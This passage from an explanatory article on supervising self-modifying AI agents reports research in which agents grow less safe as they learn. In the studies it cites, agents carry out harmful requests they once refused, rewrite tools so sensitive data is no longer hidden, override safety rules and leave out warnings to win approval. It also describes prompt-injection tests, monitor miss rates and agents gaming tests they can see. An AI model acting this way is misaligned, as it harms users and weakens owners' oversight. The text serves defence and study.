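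Soni's runtime also blocked all 432 attacks in a prompt-injection test. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms, this result is still consistent with a miss rate of about 0.7%, which would give a 75% chance of at least one miss in 200 attempts. The design is a better reason for confidence than the test result, because no action can take effect without a single-use permission from the runtime's control point.

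### Hope's 161 days

Hope is a copy of Ouroboros that has run continuously since February 2026, talking to people and rewriting its own code. In its first 161 days, to 6 August, it made 1,085 self-modification commits. Razzhigaev and colleagues also report 1,522 reviewed attempts at self-modification and a recent block rate of 63.5%.

The block rate shows that the review has an effect, but not how many bad changes got through, because a high rate could come from either a strict reviewer or a careless agent. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no miss rate, so nobody can calculate how likely Hope is to have weakened a safeguard along the way.

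If reviewers had blocked 63.5% of all 1,522 attempts, about 556 would have passed, which is only half the number of commits. Either reviewers blocked far fewer attempts in the early months, or many commits were not among the reviewed attempts. Lenient early review would be understandable in a young project, but commits that skipped review would undermine the premise that every change passes through the gate.

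An outside audit could estimate the miss rate. If someone examined 300 randomly chosen commits and found that none had loosened a safeguard, the true rate of loosening would probably be below 1%. Even then, up to about 11 of the 1,085 could have loosened one. Planting bad changes and counting how many the reviewers catch would test the review more directly.

Hope's record of recurring faults lists 40 types with 659 recurrences, which suggests that its mistakes cluster. The reviewers' mistakes may cluster too. Hope is also a single lineage, as Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge, and another copy with different users and early changes might have developed quite differently.

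### Safety that declines while the rules stay the same

In several experiments, agents became less safe as they learned, without anyone loosening a rule. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen and trains its own model on tasks built from its recent failures. After self-training, SEAgent was less safe in most risk categories on RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. It carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

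Safety can decline gradually. Shao and colleagues studied models trained by another method, Absolute-Zero, in which a model sets itself programming problems and solves them. They measured safety every 10 steps for 200 steps and found a steady decline rather than one bad update. A gate that checked only for sudden drops between neighbouring versions might have accepted every step.

An agent can also become less safe through memory alone. SE-Agent, a different system despite its name, kept the same model and only stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar effect with memories only from harmless tasks. The attack success rate rose sharply at first and never returned to its starting level. In runs of more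 than 800 steps, safety declined further, so waiting for the agent to correct itself seems unwise.

One possible reason is that agents learn what earns approval. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent remembers that refunds bring good ratings and begins to offer them to customers who haven't asked. The shop's agent might similarly learn that the owner replies more warmly to short morning reports and start leaving out warnings, while the 12 checks and the firewall stay as the owner approved them.

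Most of these results involve models from 2025 or earlier. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, as personal assistants. Each assistant could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. The self-modifying assistants completed 47.2% of later tasks, and copies that couldn't change themselves completed 35.7% of the same tasks.

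Across all the tests the researchers tried, the self-modifying assistants also broke a safety requirement more often than the fixed copies, in 32% of tests compared with 24%. The search may have widened this gap, because it was looking for cases where only the self-modifying assistant would fail. Even so, only the fixed copy failed in 242 cases, so self-modification sometimes made the assistant safer. In the tests the researchers selected, the failure rates were 43.9% and zero, but that comparison is misleading because they had searched for tests that the fixed copy would pass.

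None of these experiments gave the agent a protected set, so they don't show a tighten-only rule failing. Some of the damage in *SEABench* came through files an owner could protect. For example, one assistant rewrote a tool so it no longer hid sensitive data by default, and others overrode an earlier safety rule by adding broad "always" rules to their instructions. A direction check could have stopped the first change if the tool's default had been in the protected set, but it couldn't have stopped SEAgent's decline, because nobody knows how to tell from a model's new weights whether the model has become stricter or laxer.

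Agents can save procedures, called skills, for later use, and a faulty skill can sometimes be stopped even after it is saved. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all with the same language model. Every combination saved unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in a new session. An agent that completes a job successfully can still save a skill that contains an unsafe step along with the useful ones. The owner can catch such a skill when the agent saves it or later, when the agent loads it.

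Das and colleagues also tried monitoring the agent's written reasoning. For one of the models, Kimi K2.5, their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from changed tools. When the fault is inside a tool's code, the agent's reasoning about using the tool can look harmless.

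### Restoring a file without restoring behaviour

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether restoring an agent's approved files reverses a change for the worse. The agent's self-description, a file much like AGENTS.md, originally had instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with a version that had instructions to be brief and decisive, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original. A second model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on a scale from 1 to 7.

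| Self-description | Memories | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Built up under the edited version | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Built up under the edited version | 5.4 |

The share of the shift that remained after the restoration was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the change survived, even though the file was identical to the original. A comparison with the security baseline would have shown no drift.

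The experiment was small, with five tasks and one family of models, and Tallam calls it preliminary. It also leaves the cause uncertain. The memories came from conversations in which users said they valued speed over completeness, and one user asked the agent to remember this. An agent with the original self-description might have become almost as decisive after the same conversations. Tallam didn't test that case, so the result shows that memory can outweigh a restored file, but not that the edited file shaped the memory.

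Either way, when the shop's owner restores AGENTS.md after an incident, they should also restore the memory files to the same date, or at least read what the agent has added since. Restoring the memory files erases some useful lessons, but frequent backups reduce that loss.

Tallam also proposes a rough score for how hard each part of an agent is to supervise:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the part changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can see it. With Tallam's illustrative values, the self-description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and the model's weights 0.90. The numbers are guesses, but the order is plausible. The self-description is the easiest part for an owner to lock and compare, and it also needs the least effort to supervise.

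### What file protection can't cover

The direction check that protects a firewall rule doesn't work well for memory. A note that "the supplier's regional servers are reliable" neither tightens nor loosens a baseline, so the check would have to send it to a person, along with nearly every other note. Making memory read-only would prevent the problem but also stop the agent from learning. The owner of a model that trains itself faces the same choice, because locking the weights would end the training.

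The alternative is to test what the agent does. The owner could keep a fixed set of tests, such as a web page that asks the agent to open the firewall, and run them on a copy of the system after every few changes. Tallam recommends comparing the results with an original profile of the agent's behaviour, and tracking the total change as well as individual edits. Suppose self-training raises an agent's rate of unsafe actions from 40% to 56%. A gate that let each update raise the previous version's rate by at most one percentage point could accept the entire rise in 16 steps. If the one-point limit were measured from V₀ instead, the gate would stop the rise much sooner. The agent must not be able to read these tests or learn from them, or it may learn to pass them without becoming any safer elsewhere.

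Growing ability is harder to deal with, because an agent can become more dangerous without becoming less willing to follow rules. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "capability ratchet", in which a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in an agent's collection through all later generations. An owner can delete tools stored as ordinary files, so the paper's description of the ratchet as irreversible is too strong for them, but an agent that selects tools for usefulness has little reason to delete them.

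As the agent accumulates capabilities, the tighten-only rule protects less, because it limits which actions the agent may take but not what the agent can achieve with them. Suppose the shop's agent may read the order database and send files to the backup host. In January it can copy one folder at a time. By June it has written a tool that searches every table and packs the results into a single file, which helps it trace lost orders. Its permissions haven't changed, but if a malicious web page misleads the agent, it can now copy every customer's records to the backup host in one step.

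Switching the agent to a better language model can have the same effect at once. The new model may easily find a gap in the firewall script that the old one never found, so the 0.5% miss rate measured with the old model may no longer apply. The owner should treat a new model as a change that needs approval, repeat the trace from each harm to the files and settings that prevent it, and run the behaviour tests before the new model gets access to the server. The owner should do a similar review for new tools that combine permissions that used to be separate. The agent can delete its unused tools without asking, as long as none of the nightly checks depends on them.
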